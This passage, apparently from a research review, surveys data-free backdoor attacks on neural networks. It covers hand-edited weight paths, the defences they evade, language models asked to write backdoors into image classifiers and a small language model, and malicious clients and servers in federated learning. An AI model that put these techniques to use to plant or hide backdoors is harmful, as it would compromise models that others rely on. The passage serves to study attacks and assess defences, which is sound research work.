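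| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 90.09% | 89.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.22% | 91.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.16% | 91.33% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 95.83% | 95.76% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 96.74% | 96.70% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.51% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 74.70% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point except on ImageNet, where it fell by 2.6 to 2.7 points. Cao and colleagues suspect that on a harder task, a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to be one the network needs. An attacker without data can't check whether it is. The edit takes less than a second even without a graphics card, while Lv and colleagues' attack, which uses substitute data to fine-tune a backdoor into the network, took more than five minutes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

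Cao and colleagues also ran Hong and colleagues' attack on MNIST, using 10,000 training images to guide it. Its success rate was 94.59%, compared with 100% for Cao and colleagues' own attack, which used no data. Hong and colleagues had reported 100% for a fully connected network on the same dataset, so some of this gap may come from the reproduction, but the attack without data did at least as well.

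### What the proofs assume and cover

The abstract of *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* describes the backdoor as "provably undetectable and unremovable" by various leading defences "under mild assumptions". The main assumption is that the path stays at zero on whatever inputs the defender uses. Cao and colleagues write this condition as

$$\sum_{n \in \Gamma} |w_n (x_n - \delta_n)| \ge \lambda$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of pixels that the trigger covers, $x_n$ is the value of pixel $n$ in the defender's image, $\delta_n$ is its value in the trigger, $w_n$ is the first neuron's weight for that pixel, and $\lambda$ is the neuron's output when the trigger is present. In the toy example both weights are 1, the trigger is two white pixels and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The condition then says that the two pixels must fall short of white by at least 0.2 in total.

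For any image that meets the condition, the whole path outputs zero, so the edited network gives exactly the same answer as it would with the path deleted. Without the path, the network has no backdoor. Cao and colleagues derive three results from this.

| The defender | What they prove, if every input used leaves the path at zero |
|---|---|
| Looks only at the model's outputs on a set of inputs | The test gives the same verdict on the backdoored network as on the clean one |
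| Looks only at how the outputs change when the input changes slightly (the gradient) | The test again gives the same verdict on both |
| Fine-tunes the model on a set of examples | The weights along the path don't change, so the backdoor stays |

The third result holds because training adjusts a weight in proportion to its influence on the error, and weights along a path that outputs zero have no influence. The proof accounts only for the error on the examples, so it doesn't cover weight decay, which many training runs also use and which pulls every weight slightly towards zero whether or not it affects the error.

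Cao and colleagues calculate that, for a trigger of four by four pixels and example values of $\lambda$ and the weights, a clean image has at most about a three in a billion chance of activating the path. But this calculation assumes that pixels are independent and equally likely to have any brightness. Real pixels are neither, since a patch of snow or sky makes many neighbouring pixels bright together. Their count on real test images is better evidence. Over all ten combinations, every triggered image activated the path, and exactly one clean image did, a picture from Fashion-MNIST.

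The proofs do not cover a defender who reads the weights, deletes neurons or examines suspicious inputs once the model is in use. Cao and colleagues point out that their edits leave an unusual number of weights at exactly zero, which a defender could count. They report that a modified version of the attack avoids this check and still succeeds every time, but it no longer has the theoretical guarantees.

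### Tests against six defences

Cao and colleagues tested the attack, mainly on MNIST, against two defences that try to detect a backdoor and four that try to remove it.

| Defence | What it does | Result on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one class | Flagged none of five backdoored models |
| MNTD | Uses a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models by their outputs | Flagged none of five for either network |
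| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean data, here the entire training set | Success rate stayed high |
| Fine-pruning | Deletes neurons that are barely active on clean data, then fine-tunes | Success rate stayed high, for an adapted attack |
| I-BAU | Looks for harmful patterns and trains the model to resist them | Success rate stayed at 100% |
| Lipschitz pruning | Deletes neurons that amplify their input unusually strongly | Success rate stayed high, for an adapted attack |

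The Neural Cleanse result follows from how the attack works. Neural Cleanse starts with clean images and searches for small changes that push them towards a class, but a backdoor path that outputs zero on those images provides no information about which changes would help.

The two pruning defences are different, because fine-pruning targets neurons that are inactive on clean data, like those the original attack uses. Cao and colleagues adapted their attack to each one. The version made for fine-pruning also got past the other five defences, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which defence to expect. However, its path is also active on clean images, so the proofs don't apply to it, and no version in the experiments has both the proven guarantees and resistance to pruning.

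I-BAU removed the backdoor on CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's success rate to 10%, about chance. But it also reduced clean accuracy from 80.15% to 18.59%, which makes the model useless. A seventh defence, PatchCleanser, worked better. It covers parts of each incoming image and checks whether the model's answers agree. On ImageNet, it reduced the attack to random guessing when the trigger was small, but larger triggers and an adapted attack evaded it.

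The evidence that defences fail is weaker than the evidence that the attack works. Each detection rate comes from five backdoored models per network, and most of the tests used handwritten digits. The defence survey *SoK*, which reviews 183 papers, found that defence results on toy datasets don't carry over to realistic ones.

Later detectors also target cases the proofs don't cover. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describe two that need no data and examine only the last part of the network. Both teams tested their detectors on Cao and colleagues' attack and about twenty others, and detected 99.03% and 97.17% of all the backdoored models, respectively. These rates combine all the attacks, so the rate for Cao and colleagues' attack could be higher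 or lower.

### Transformers, and language models as editors

Cao and colleagues tested fully connected and convolutional networks and left transformers to future work. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried the attack on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.83% to 2.12%, and the backdoor never worked. In a convolutional network, the trigger's signal stays in its own part of the image from layer to layer, but a transformer mixes it with information from all the other patches.

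The researchers who ran this test had a rival method, and a more careful adaptation might have done better. Their own edits, which also use no data or training, succeeded on 99.85% to 100% of triggered images in three vision transformers and lowered accuracy by 0.47 to 1.32 percentage points. Transformers can therefore be backdoored this way, but an attacker has to design the edit for the architecture.

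Another version of the backdoor, which requires at least two of three triggers, worked on an average of 98.72% of images that had at least two. One defence designed for transformers cut the success rate to 14.38% when two triggers were present, but the rate was still 98.82% with all three.

Designing such an edit used to require an expert. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether five general-purpose language models could do it. Each model received a trained network's weights and a plain-English description of the backdoor. It had no examples of the task and couldn't run the network or compute gradients, though it could look up public reference material for the image classifiers. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the only model that succeeded on all three networks.

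| Edited network | Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Weights changed | Language models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | Handwritten digits | 94.99% → 94.99% | 0.58% → 100% | 6 | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91.96% → 90.53% | 1.29% → 100% | 83,407 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Sorting news articles by topic | 94.79% → 94.50% | 0.94% → 100% | 119,300 | 1 of 5 |

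The third network is a small language model with about half a billion weights, and the trigger was a single word added to the end of an article. The 119,300 changed weights are about 0.02% of the total. Editing fewer weights didn't always do less damage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed only 29,769 weights in the network that classifies photographs, but clean accuracy dropped to 69.47%, and the network labelled 24.41% of ordinary pictures of other things as aeroplanes, the attacker's chosen class.

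These results show that such edits are possible, but not how reliably a language model produces them. The researchers lacked complete records of every attempt, so they can't say how often a request would fail or a model would refuse. The edited networks are also small by current standards. The researchers mention one attack aimed at larger systems, Lazarus, in which a team at Microsoft reprogrammed a few dormant neurons so that a trigger makes a language-model agent take malicious actions. Lazarus chooses its edits by observing the model's internal activity, so its limits on running the model are looser than those in the small-network experiments.

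### A finished model, handed over whole

All of these attacks take place in the supply chain, and in each case the victim runs exactly the weights that the attacker wrote. Hong and colleagues describe three attackers: a company that trains models for customers, someone who downloads a public model and republishes it with a backdoor, and an employee who edits the employer's model. Garg and colleagues add an attacker who breaks into the server that hosts the weights.

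A client in federated learning has no such control. Suppose the toy neuron started with weights of 0.3 and −0.2 and a bias of 0.1, and the attacker changes these to 1, 1 and −1.8. If the attacker is one of ten equal clients and the other nine leave the neuron unchanged, plain averaging gives weights of 0.37 and −0.08 and a bias of −0.09. The neuron then outputs 0.20 when the trigger is present and 0.23 on an ordinary picture whose two pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.2, so it no longer responds only to the trigger.

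Model replacement could restore the edit, but the other clients would keep training the model afterward. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning result suggests that honest training might leave an intact path unchanged, but their proof assumes that the path is already complete and that the training data never activates it. In a federated model that is still being trained, the path would first have to remain intact after averaging. Garg and colleagues name federated learning as a setting where weight changes like theirs would be a threat, and Cao and colleagues list it as a possible extension, but neither team ran a federated experiment.

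## Has direct weight editing been carried over to federated learning?

Direct weight editing has been only partly carried over to federated learning. Several teams have designed attacks in which a malicious client changes a small, chosen part of the model, and some of these attacks get past defences that stop ordinary data poisoning. But all of those clients had data from the task and trained on it. Other researchers have studied a malicious server, which sees none of the clients' data but decides what model everyone receives.

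### Flipping the signs of unimportant weights

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) presents an attack in which a malicious client flips the signs of selected weights. Suppose a trigger consists of white pixels, and a neuron multiplies one of those pixels by a weight of −0.2, which makes the neuron respond less to the trigger. Changing the weight to +0.2 makes the neuron respond more, without changing the weight's magnitude. The client looks for a small fraction of weights that seem to matter least to the main task and flips those whose signs work against the trigger. It goes through the network layer by layer, running a few sample images with and without the trigger to find which signs to flip next.

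Flipping makes the network react to the trigger but doesn't connect that reaction to the attacker's chosen answer. The client therefore has to train the edited model on its own data, with and without the trigger. The client also adjusts the trigger's pattern to suit the network.

Averaging also weakens a sign flip. If four of 20 equally weighted clients submit +0.2 and the other 16 leave the weight at −0.2, the new global weight is −0.12. If the four flip it again in the next round, it becomes −0.072. As long as the attackers are in the minority, flipping alone can shrink the weight towards zero but can't make it positive.

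Fang and Chen added the parts of their attack one at a time and measured the attack success rate after 100 rounds. Their results also suggest that flipping contributes little.

| What the malicious clients did | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on triggered examples | 84.45% | 65.52% |
| Flipped signs as well | 85.58% | 67.49% |
| Adjusted the trigger as well | 98.79% | 99.90% |

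Flipping helped more in earlier rounds. On Tiny-ImageNet, it added about 20 percentage points after 50 rounds but only two after 100. Most of the attack's advantage over ordinary training came from the adjusted trigger.

The full attack, with four malicious clients out of 20, was tested against seven defences. Three of these are meant to clean the global model by pruning it or by training a new model to imitate the clients' models, but none of the three removed the backdoor. Robust Learning Rate treats the clients' updates as votes on the direction in which each weight should change, and reverses the change when too few clients agree. It failed because the attack altered too few weights to affect many of these votes. DeepSight, which groups similar clients and rejects suspicious groups, failed when the clients' data differed greatly.

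Bulyan, a stricter aggregation rule, did better. It requires most of a set of vetted updates to agree on each value. Fang and Chen adapted their attack to Bulyan and varied the number of malicious clients.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.36% | 9.98% |
| 4 | 61.20% | 92.51% |
| 6 | 80.87% | 99.98% |
| 8 | 88.89% | 100% |

Bulyan is meant to tolerate up to four malicious clients out of 20, so it failed within its own limit. It was built to stop untargeted sabotage, and a defence that does this can still let a backdoor through. The seventh defence, CRFL, clips the model's weights and adds random noise. With enough noise, it stopped the attack in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy.

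### Weights that other clients barely change

A backdoor also has to survive the other clients' training. In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of the model that this training hardly changes. They call these parts redundant neurons, although the attack selects individual weights.

The malicious client first behaves honestly for some rounds and records which weights in the global model barely change. It then picks the ones among them that respond more to the trigger than to ordinary inputs, and trains only those weights on a mixture of ordinary and trigger examples. It uses random noise as a rough substitute for the other clients' data, to make the backdoor less sensitive to what those clients train on. Finally, the client increases some weights by hand along the path that the trigger activates. This last step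 is direct editing, but it only strengthens a backdoor the client has already trained with its own data.

Each experiment had one malicious client, out of 10 for detecting retinal disease and for recognising faces, 51 for predicting loan status, and 100 for detecting malicious comments. With less than a fifth of the weights selected, the model gave the attacker's answer to over 88% of the trigger inputs on each of the four tasks.

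Changing fewer weights also did less damage to the main task. On the loan data, accuracy fell by about 4.3%, compared with 21.3% when the attacker changed the whole model. In face recognition, it fell by 21.4% instead of 46.2%, but a server would still detect the smaller drop. In that experiment, each person's photographs all belonged to a single client, so the attacker's model overfitted to the few people it was trained on.

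Shi and colleagues found that five other aggregation rules, including Krum and Multi-Krum, had little effect on the attack. Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about its training data, weakened the backdoor, as did fine-pruning, but both reduced accuracy more than the team considered acceptable. The attack also worked on four existing federated learning platforms, including TensorFlow Federated. In the main experiments the triggers were unaltered inputs from a related source, so those results are less informative about triggers that an attacker could add to any picture.

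### Layers that carry the backdoor

Another approach is to choose whole layers to poison. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small image classifier on clean data and a copy of it on poisoned data. When they replaced individual layers of the poisoned model with their clean versions, the backdoor stopped working only when they replaced the first fully connected layer. Putting the poisoned version of that layer into the clean model was enough to transfer the backdoor. In larger networks, the backdoor also depended on small sets of layers. Zhuang and colleagues call such layers backdoor-critical.

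In the attack, a malicious client runs this analysis on the current global model and submits a model poisoned only in the critical layers. The client needs clean and poisoned examples for training, and more of both for testing the swaps. The attackers also use models trained on the clean examples to see what an honest update looks like.

Zhuang and colleagues used 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server picked ten clients per round, one of which was always malicious. The table gives average success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with data that differed between clients.

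| Aggregation rule or defence | Ordinary data poisoning | Critical layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.53% | 89.12% |
| FLTrust | 75.84% | 71.52% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 60.83% | 82.14% |
| FLAME | 7.22% | 90.15% |
| Multi-Krum | 3.95% | 90.12% |
| FLDetector | 5.21% | 86.56% |
| FLARE | 6.24% | 53.72% |

The attack had the largest advantage over ordinary poisoning against defences that reject unusual updates. FLAME and Multi-Krum accepted about 93% of its malicious updates but at most 6% of those from ordinary poisoning. The attack had no advantage against FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small dataset. On the small classifier, Robust Learning Rate stopped the attack completely, although a variant of the attack designed against that defence succeeded 66% of the time.

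The backdoor's success depended on which layers the attackers poisoned. When they poisoned the critical layers, it worked on 83.86% of triggered images in one network and 89.9% in another. In a control experiment with the same number of non-critical layers, those rates fell to 3.36% and 46.48%, although FLAME still accepted 98.5% of the attackers' updates. So an attacker can get past FLAME by changing a small part of the model, but needs data to find a part where the backdoor will work.

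Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that strict defences may still catch the attack if a malicious client multiplies its update by a large factor, as in model replacement. They found that the attack could work when only 2% of clients were malicious, though those clients kept submitting poisoned updates over many rounds. A 2025 successor, *Persistent and Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Layerwise Model Poisoning*, reports lasting backdoors from attackers who take part only briefly, in tests on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and Reddit text.

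Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, added another training step after the swap. A poisoned layer was trained alongside other poisoned layers, so it may not work well in a clean model. The malicious client therefore retrains the critical layers on poisoned data while keeping the rest fixed. Again, 10% of the 100 clients were malicious.

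| Network | Success under plain averaging | Lowest success under any other rule tested |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.67% | 92.01% (Multi-Krum) |
| VGG-19 | 96.00% | 71.45% (FLTrust) |
| Small convolutional network | 99.96% | 66.28% (FLAME) |

Foroughi and colleagues describe these as results from their best runs, but their figures for two older attacks match the averages in Zhuang and colleagues' paper to two decimal places. If they compared their own best runs with those averages, the new attack will look better than it is.

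Defenders have also started to look at individual layers. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes a defence that uses each layer's importance to find malicious clients. Its tests cover three attack families, including the split trigger, but not the critical-layer attacks.

### When the server is the attacker

*FedSurrogate* assumes an honest server, because the server runs the defence. A malicious server could skip the defence. It could also write a backdoor into the global model without the dilution that limits a client.

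When one of ten clients edited the toy neuron to respond to two white pixels, averaging undid most of the change. A malicious server can average the honest updates first and then make the edit, so every client receives the attacker's edit unchanged.

*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced an edit that suits this situation, though it was designed for finished models on users' devices. The attacker separately trains a very narrow subnetwork to output nearly zero on ordinary images and a large number when the trigger is present. The attacker then overwrites an equally narrow path through the victim's model with this subnetwork, disconnects the path from its neighbours and connects its output to the chosen class. This requires knowing the model's architecture, but not its weights, and having a small number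 of unlabelled clean images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor had a 100% success rate in a VGG-16 network and reduced clean accuracy by 0.02%.

*DABS* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a malicious server make this edit. In the experiment, 100 clients trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ten at a time. The server trained its subnetwork on Tiny-ImageNet photographs without using their labels. Once the global model had converged, the server inserted the subnetwork every ten rounds. Sun and colleagues compared this with a server that inserted it once, at the end of training, and with a single malicious client that attacked in every round. The table gives the final success rates, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

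| Attack | White patch, similar client data | White patch, different client data | Logo, similar client data | Logo, different client data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client poisons its data | 100% (1.75) | 0.02% (5.98) | 12.34% (1.47) | 13.27% (5.94) |
| Client inserts the subnetwork | 99.92% (0.93) | 84.08% (3.28) | 8.89% (1.24) | 12.55% (3.64) |
| Server inserts it once | 96.84% (3.29) | 100% (0.28) | 99.60% (7.85) | 99.81% (0.54) |
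| Server inserts it every ten rounds | 100% (0.42) | 100% (0.17) | 99.76% (0.26) | 99.86% (0.23) |

The server succeeded with both triggers, but the client succeeded only with the white patch. Sun and colleagues call the accuracy loss from a single insertion unacceptable, but that applies mainly to cases where the clients had similar data. Repeated insertion lowered accuracy by less than half a point in every case, probably because honest clients repaired the damage between insertions.

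Honest clients' training could also undo the attacker's edits. If ordinary images sometimes activate the inserted path, training will tend to weaken it, and training can also restore connections that the server has cut. Sun and colleagues report consistent success, but their server kept renewing the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show how long one insertion would last. A server that makes its change after the final round avoids this problem, unless the recipients keep training their copies.

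Sun and colleagues do not require the server's images to resemble the clients' data. Their experiment barely tests dissimilar data, since Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain small photographs of everyday things. *DABS* is a short workshop paper that covers one network and one task, and the result might differ for medical scans or text.

### Rebuilding data from the model

A server can also implant a backdoor without outside images. In *DaBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2023), the server works backwards from the global model to generate a dummy dataset. It adds the trigger to some of the examples, gives them the target label and retrains part of the model on the whole set. On MNIST, the attack success rate was 99.6% and clean accuracy was 96.3%. *DaBA* calls the attack data-free because the server never collects any images. But the dummy dataset reflects what the model has learned from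 the clients' data, and the server still trains the backdoor instead of calculating it from the weights.

*Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to backdoor one client and leave the others alone. Its example is a group of banks training a shared credit-scoring model, where the attacker has a grudge against only one bank. The server could send that bank a different model, but the paper assumes that clients submit their updates anonymously, so the server must first work out which updates come from the victim.

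The server saves every model that the clients submit and uses a generative network to produce 5,000 images per client that resemble that client's data. It then privately simulates the whole federation on these images. Since the source of each simulated model is known, the server can use these models to train another network to recognise models from the same client. It applies this network to the real submissions to track each client from round to round. Near the end of training, the server retrains the global model with a backdoor and sends that version only to the victim.

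| Dataset | Clients | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5 | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 | 94% |
| EMNIST (letters) | 13 | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10 | 84% |

For the first three datasets, the trigger was four white pixels, and the backdoor only made the model misclassify one class as another, such as zeros as nines. The network that matched models to clients was right 78% to 97% of the time. These federations were small, and the network would have many more models to tell apart if there were thousands of clients.

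It isn't clear how much data the server needs. The paper's algorithm builds the poisoned training set from the generated images, but its description of the attacker also mentions a held-out training set. The server does need to see each client's model separately. Secure aggregation would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop DABS or DaBA, which need only the global model.

### A ready-made edit from a client

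The subnetwork attack is the closest researchers have come to testing a ready-made weight edit from a client. In Sun and colleagues' version, the success rate varied widely from round to round, so the final figures of 99.92% and 84.08% for the white patch each describe only a single round. When they added more malicious clients using the logo as the trigger, the model became less accurate and the backdoor didn't become more successful.

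Zhuang and colleagues got steadier results when they tried the same attack on a ResNet-18, with 10% of clients malicious. These are average success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Client data | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted subnetwork | Similar | 97.92% | 2.61% | 4.36% |
| Inserted subnetwork | Different | 96.66% | 3.52% | 4.81% |
| Critical layers | Similar | 95.38% | 95.21% | 98.17% |
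| Critical layers | Different | 87.34% | 93.64% | 89.51% |

Shi and colleagues had argued that inserting a backdoored component into a model could hardly work in federated learning, because averaging would overwrite it. The results under plain averaging contradict this, at least when an attacker takes part in every round. The defenses Multi-Krum and FLAME stopped the attack. The subnetwork replaces only about 3% of the model's parameters, but Zhuang and colleagues found that this makes the submitted model look very different from those from honest clients.

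Neither experiment shows that a client can implant a backdoor this way without any data. The attacker has to train the subnetwork on images before inserting it, and Qi and colleagues' original method calls for clean samples similar to the victim's data. Cao and colleagues needed no data, but they edited classifiers after training had finished.

No published study appears to show whether a client's handcrafted weight edit, made without any data, survives averaging. The fake clients in Li and colleagues' experiments have no task data, but they train on substitute data instead of editing weights by hand.

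## Can unrelated or random data stand in for the missing training data?

An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model, rather than editing the weights directly, needs inputs to train on, but those inputs don't have to come from the model's task. Researchers have backdoored a face recogniser with images computed from the recogniser itself, classifiers of everyday objects with photographs of faces, and federated image models with road signs or random noise. The evidence is strong for models that have already been trained, but for federated learning it rests mostly on one paper, in which fake clients attacked a model that was almost fully trained.

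### Inputs rebuilt from the model

A trained classifier retains much information about its training data. Someone with the weights can start from a meaningless image and adjust its pixels until the model assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. Liu and colleagues used this technique in a backdoor attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018). As Lv and colleagues describe it, the attacker computes a trigger and one image per label from the network, stamps the trigger on some of the images and retrains the network on the whole set.

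The attack had a 95.5% success rate on VGGFace, a network that recognises 2,622 people, and reduced clean accuracy by 3.68 percentage points to 75.4%. Generating the images took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. The method also needs class labels as targets, so it can't produce data for models that generate images or captions.

Lv and colleagues used existing pictures instead of reconstructing them. With the same network and trigger, their attack reached a success rate of 96.86% and a clean accuracy of 76.85% in 14 minutes. The times for the two attacks come from different computers, and Lv and colleagues couldn't match the older attack's published performance on theirs. Their substitute pictures also weren't very far from the task, since they came from another collection of faces.

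### Copying the clean model's answers

Training on unrelated images would normally ruin a classifier's accuracy. Lv and colleagues avoid this by training the backdoored model to imitate the clean one.

Suppose an attacker gives a classifier for cats, dogs and birds a photograph of a speed-limit sign. None of its answers can be right, but it still produces scores, say 1.2 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and −0.5 for "bird". The attacker keeps an untouched copy of the model and trains a second copy to give the same three scores on the plain sign but answer "bird" when the sign carries the trigger. The untouched copy provides the target scores, so the attacker needs no labels. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called knowledge distillation.

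With $f$ for the clean model, $f'$ for the backdoored one, $s$ for a substitute input, $\tilde{s}$ for the same input with the trigger and $\tau$ for the attacker's target, the aims are

$$f'(s) \approx f(s), \qquad f'(\tilde{s}) = \tau$$

An attacker who trains on road signs needs the backdoor to work on cats and dogs as well, without reducing clean accuracy on them. Lv and colleagues argue that the backdoor carries over because the network learns the link between the trigger and the target and treats the rest of the picture as noise, so one background works about as well as another. A model that is forgetting its original task will also start to score road signs differently, so training that keeps those scores stable should prevent most of the forgetting and preserve clean accuracy.

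A single neuron with three inputs shows why this can work with data that looks nothing like the real data. Suppose the third input is a pixel that is zero (black) unless the trigger is present. The attacker changes the three weights by $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$.

| Input | Values | Change in the neuron's total |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute A | 1.0, 0.2, 0 | $d_1 + 0.2d_2$ |
| Substitute B | 0.3, 1.0, 0 | $0.3d_1 + d_2$ |
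| Ordinary picture | 0.6, 0.7, 0 | $0.6d_1 + 0.7d_2$ |
| Ordinary picture with the trigger | 0.6, 0.7, 1 | $0.6d_1 + 0.7d_2 + d_3$ |

The totals for both substitutes stay the same only if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are zero. The total for the ordinary picture then stays the same too, although the attacker has never seen that picture, and $d_3$ can still be used for the backdoor. If the attacker had only Substitute A, a change of −0.2 in the first weight and 1 in the second would look harmless, but it would shift the total for the ordinary picture by 0.58. So the substitutes have to be varied enough to reveal harmful changes, but they don't have to resemble the task's data. Real networks are far from linear, and training makes the scores only roughly equal, so this example gives a reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

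Lv and colleagues tested how much imitation contributes to their method. They used photographs of celebrities to backdoor two models trained on ImageNet, once with their method and once with ordinary data poisoning. Poisoning produced backdoor success rates of 99.95% and 100%, but clean accuracy dropped to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. With imitation, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

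The two aims can still conflict. When Lv and colleagues kept the balance between them fixed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13.70 points, compared with about one point when they adjusted it during training. Li and colleagues later kept the balance fixed in *DarkFed* and lost little accuracy, so the adjustment may matter only in some set-ups.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, needed even less data. Their attacker has only photographs of a particular outsider and wants a face-recognition model to accept that person as a registered user. The attack uses the photographs both to teach the model the false identity and to keep its other outputs close to the clean model's. Without this constraint, they write, the model tends to put every face in the target class. They expected a lower success rate than with a fixed trigger, because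 a trigger is easier to memorise than a person's appearance. Adding either unrelated data or inputs rebuilt from the model improved the attack, which fits the idea that variety helps.

### Photographs, text and tables

Lv and colleagues tried their method on several kinds of model. The table covers the classifiers.

| Task | Model | Substitute data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
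| ImageNet photographs | Vision transformer | Celebrity faces | 80.56% → 80.22% | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG16 | Celebrity faces | 70.52% → 70.16% | 99.31% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | Convolutional network | CIFAR-100 photographs | 98.08% → 96.10% | 94.46% |
| Faces (VGGFace) | VGG16 | Other faces | 79.08% → 77.22% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, without overlapping images | 90.38% → 89.37% | 99.71% |
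| Film reviews, positive or negative | GPT-2 | Sentences from news articles | 83.55% → 81.70% | 100% |
| Census records, income above $50,000 | TabNet | Data on forest cover | 80.62% → 80.65% | 98.19% |

The attack also worked on models that don't classify. One model redraws pictures of clothing, and the trigger made it draw an ankle boot whatever the input. Its output scored 0.94 for similarity to the intended boot, where 1 means identical. Another writes captions for photographs, and the trigger made it produce a caption close to a fixed sentence about a woman holding a cat in a kitchen.

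Some of these substitutes closely resemble the data they replace. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 and similar images, and one set of faces resembles another. The celebrity faces used on ImageNet and the forest data used on census records are better tests of whether unrelated data works. The success rates for reviews and census records should be compared with those of the clean models, which already gave the attacker's answer on 50.73% and 59.78% of triggered inputs, respectively. Both tasks have only two possible answers.

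The attacker doesn't need much substitute data. For the vision transformer, Lv and colleagues started with 162,770 celebrity photographs, discarded 98% of them as redundant, and still had a 100% attack success rate with the remaining 3,255.

The lack of real data did matter when the trigger was small. In the main image-classification tests, the trigger covered 6.25% of the picture, which is an 8×8-pixel square in CIFAR-10. The table compares this trigger with smaller ones in the same fixed colour pattern.

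| Trigger size on CIFAR-10 | Poisoning with the real data | Substitute data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels | 95.27% | 51.97% |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 98.22% | 86.79% |
| 6 × 6 pixels | 99.47% | 91.02% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 99.89% | 99.71% |

A pattern computed to suit the network raised the rate for the smallest trigger to 90.77%. An attacker without data could therefore still use a small trigger, but would have less choice about what it looks like. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for small patterns, found the backdoors with 4×4 and 6×6 pixel triggers but missed those with 8×8 and 12×12 pixel triggers.

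All of these attacks were on finished models, so nobody else's training diluted the result.

### Fake clients with road signs

Li and colleagues applied the method to federated learning because they thought earlier attacks assumed too many malicious participants. In experiments, the attacker often controls about 20% of the clients, all with real task data, while in industry the attacker might control 1% or less. They tested model replacement and 3DFed, a more elaborate attack from 2023, at both levels against norm clipping, one of the simplest defences.

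| Attack | Success with 20% malicious clients | Success with 1% malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 97.93% | 0.53% |
| 3DFed | 98.71% | 0.52% |

Clean accuracy was about 90% in all four cases. Li and colleagues suspect that with so few attackers, the honest updates outweigh the malicious ones. The failure of two attacks with 1% of clients doesn't mean that all attacks would fail. Model replacement had worked with 1% of clients when there was no norm clipping, which directly counters the scaling it uses. *Attack of the Tails* reported success with equally few clients for rare inputs.

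The success rates at 1% are also oddly low. The 20% figures match Li and colleagues' later results for CIFAR-10, where they report that the clean starting model already scored 8.77% because their measure includes images that already belong to the target class. A rate near 0.5% is well below that, so they probably counted differently here, though the attacks failed on either measure.

They address this by raising the attacker's share with fake clients, which an attacker could run as emulated phones. A real project might not admit enough of them. The idea came from *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), in which fake clients send crafted updates to make the global model inaccurate but don't implant a backdoor. Implanting a backdoor is harder because a fake client has to preserve the model's accuracy without any examples of the task.

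Li and colleagues first checked whether substitute data would work on a single model, with no federation. They tested three image tasks with six sets of training inputs, made up of the tasks' own three datasets and three sets of random noise. In the noise sets, each pixel's brightness came from a wide bell curve, a bell curve a fifth as wide, or a uniform distribution, in which every brightness was equally likely. These are the attack success rates.

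| Inputs used to train the backdoor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Road signs | 99.81% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise, wide bell curve | 98.36% | 96.72% | 99.35% |
| Noise, uniform | 93.19% | 95.45% | 97.99% |
| Noise, narrow bell curve | 79.63% | 75.25% | 83.54% |

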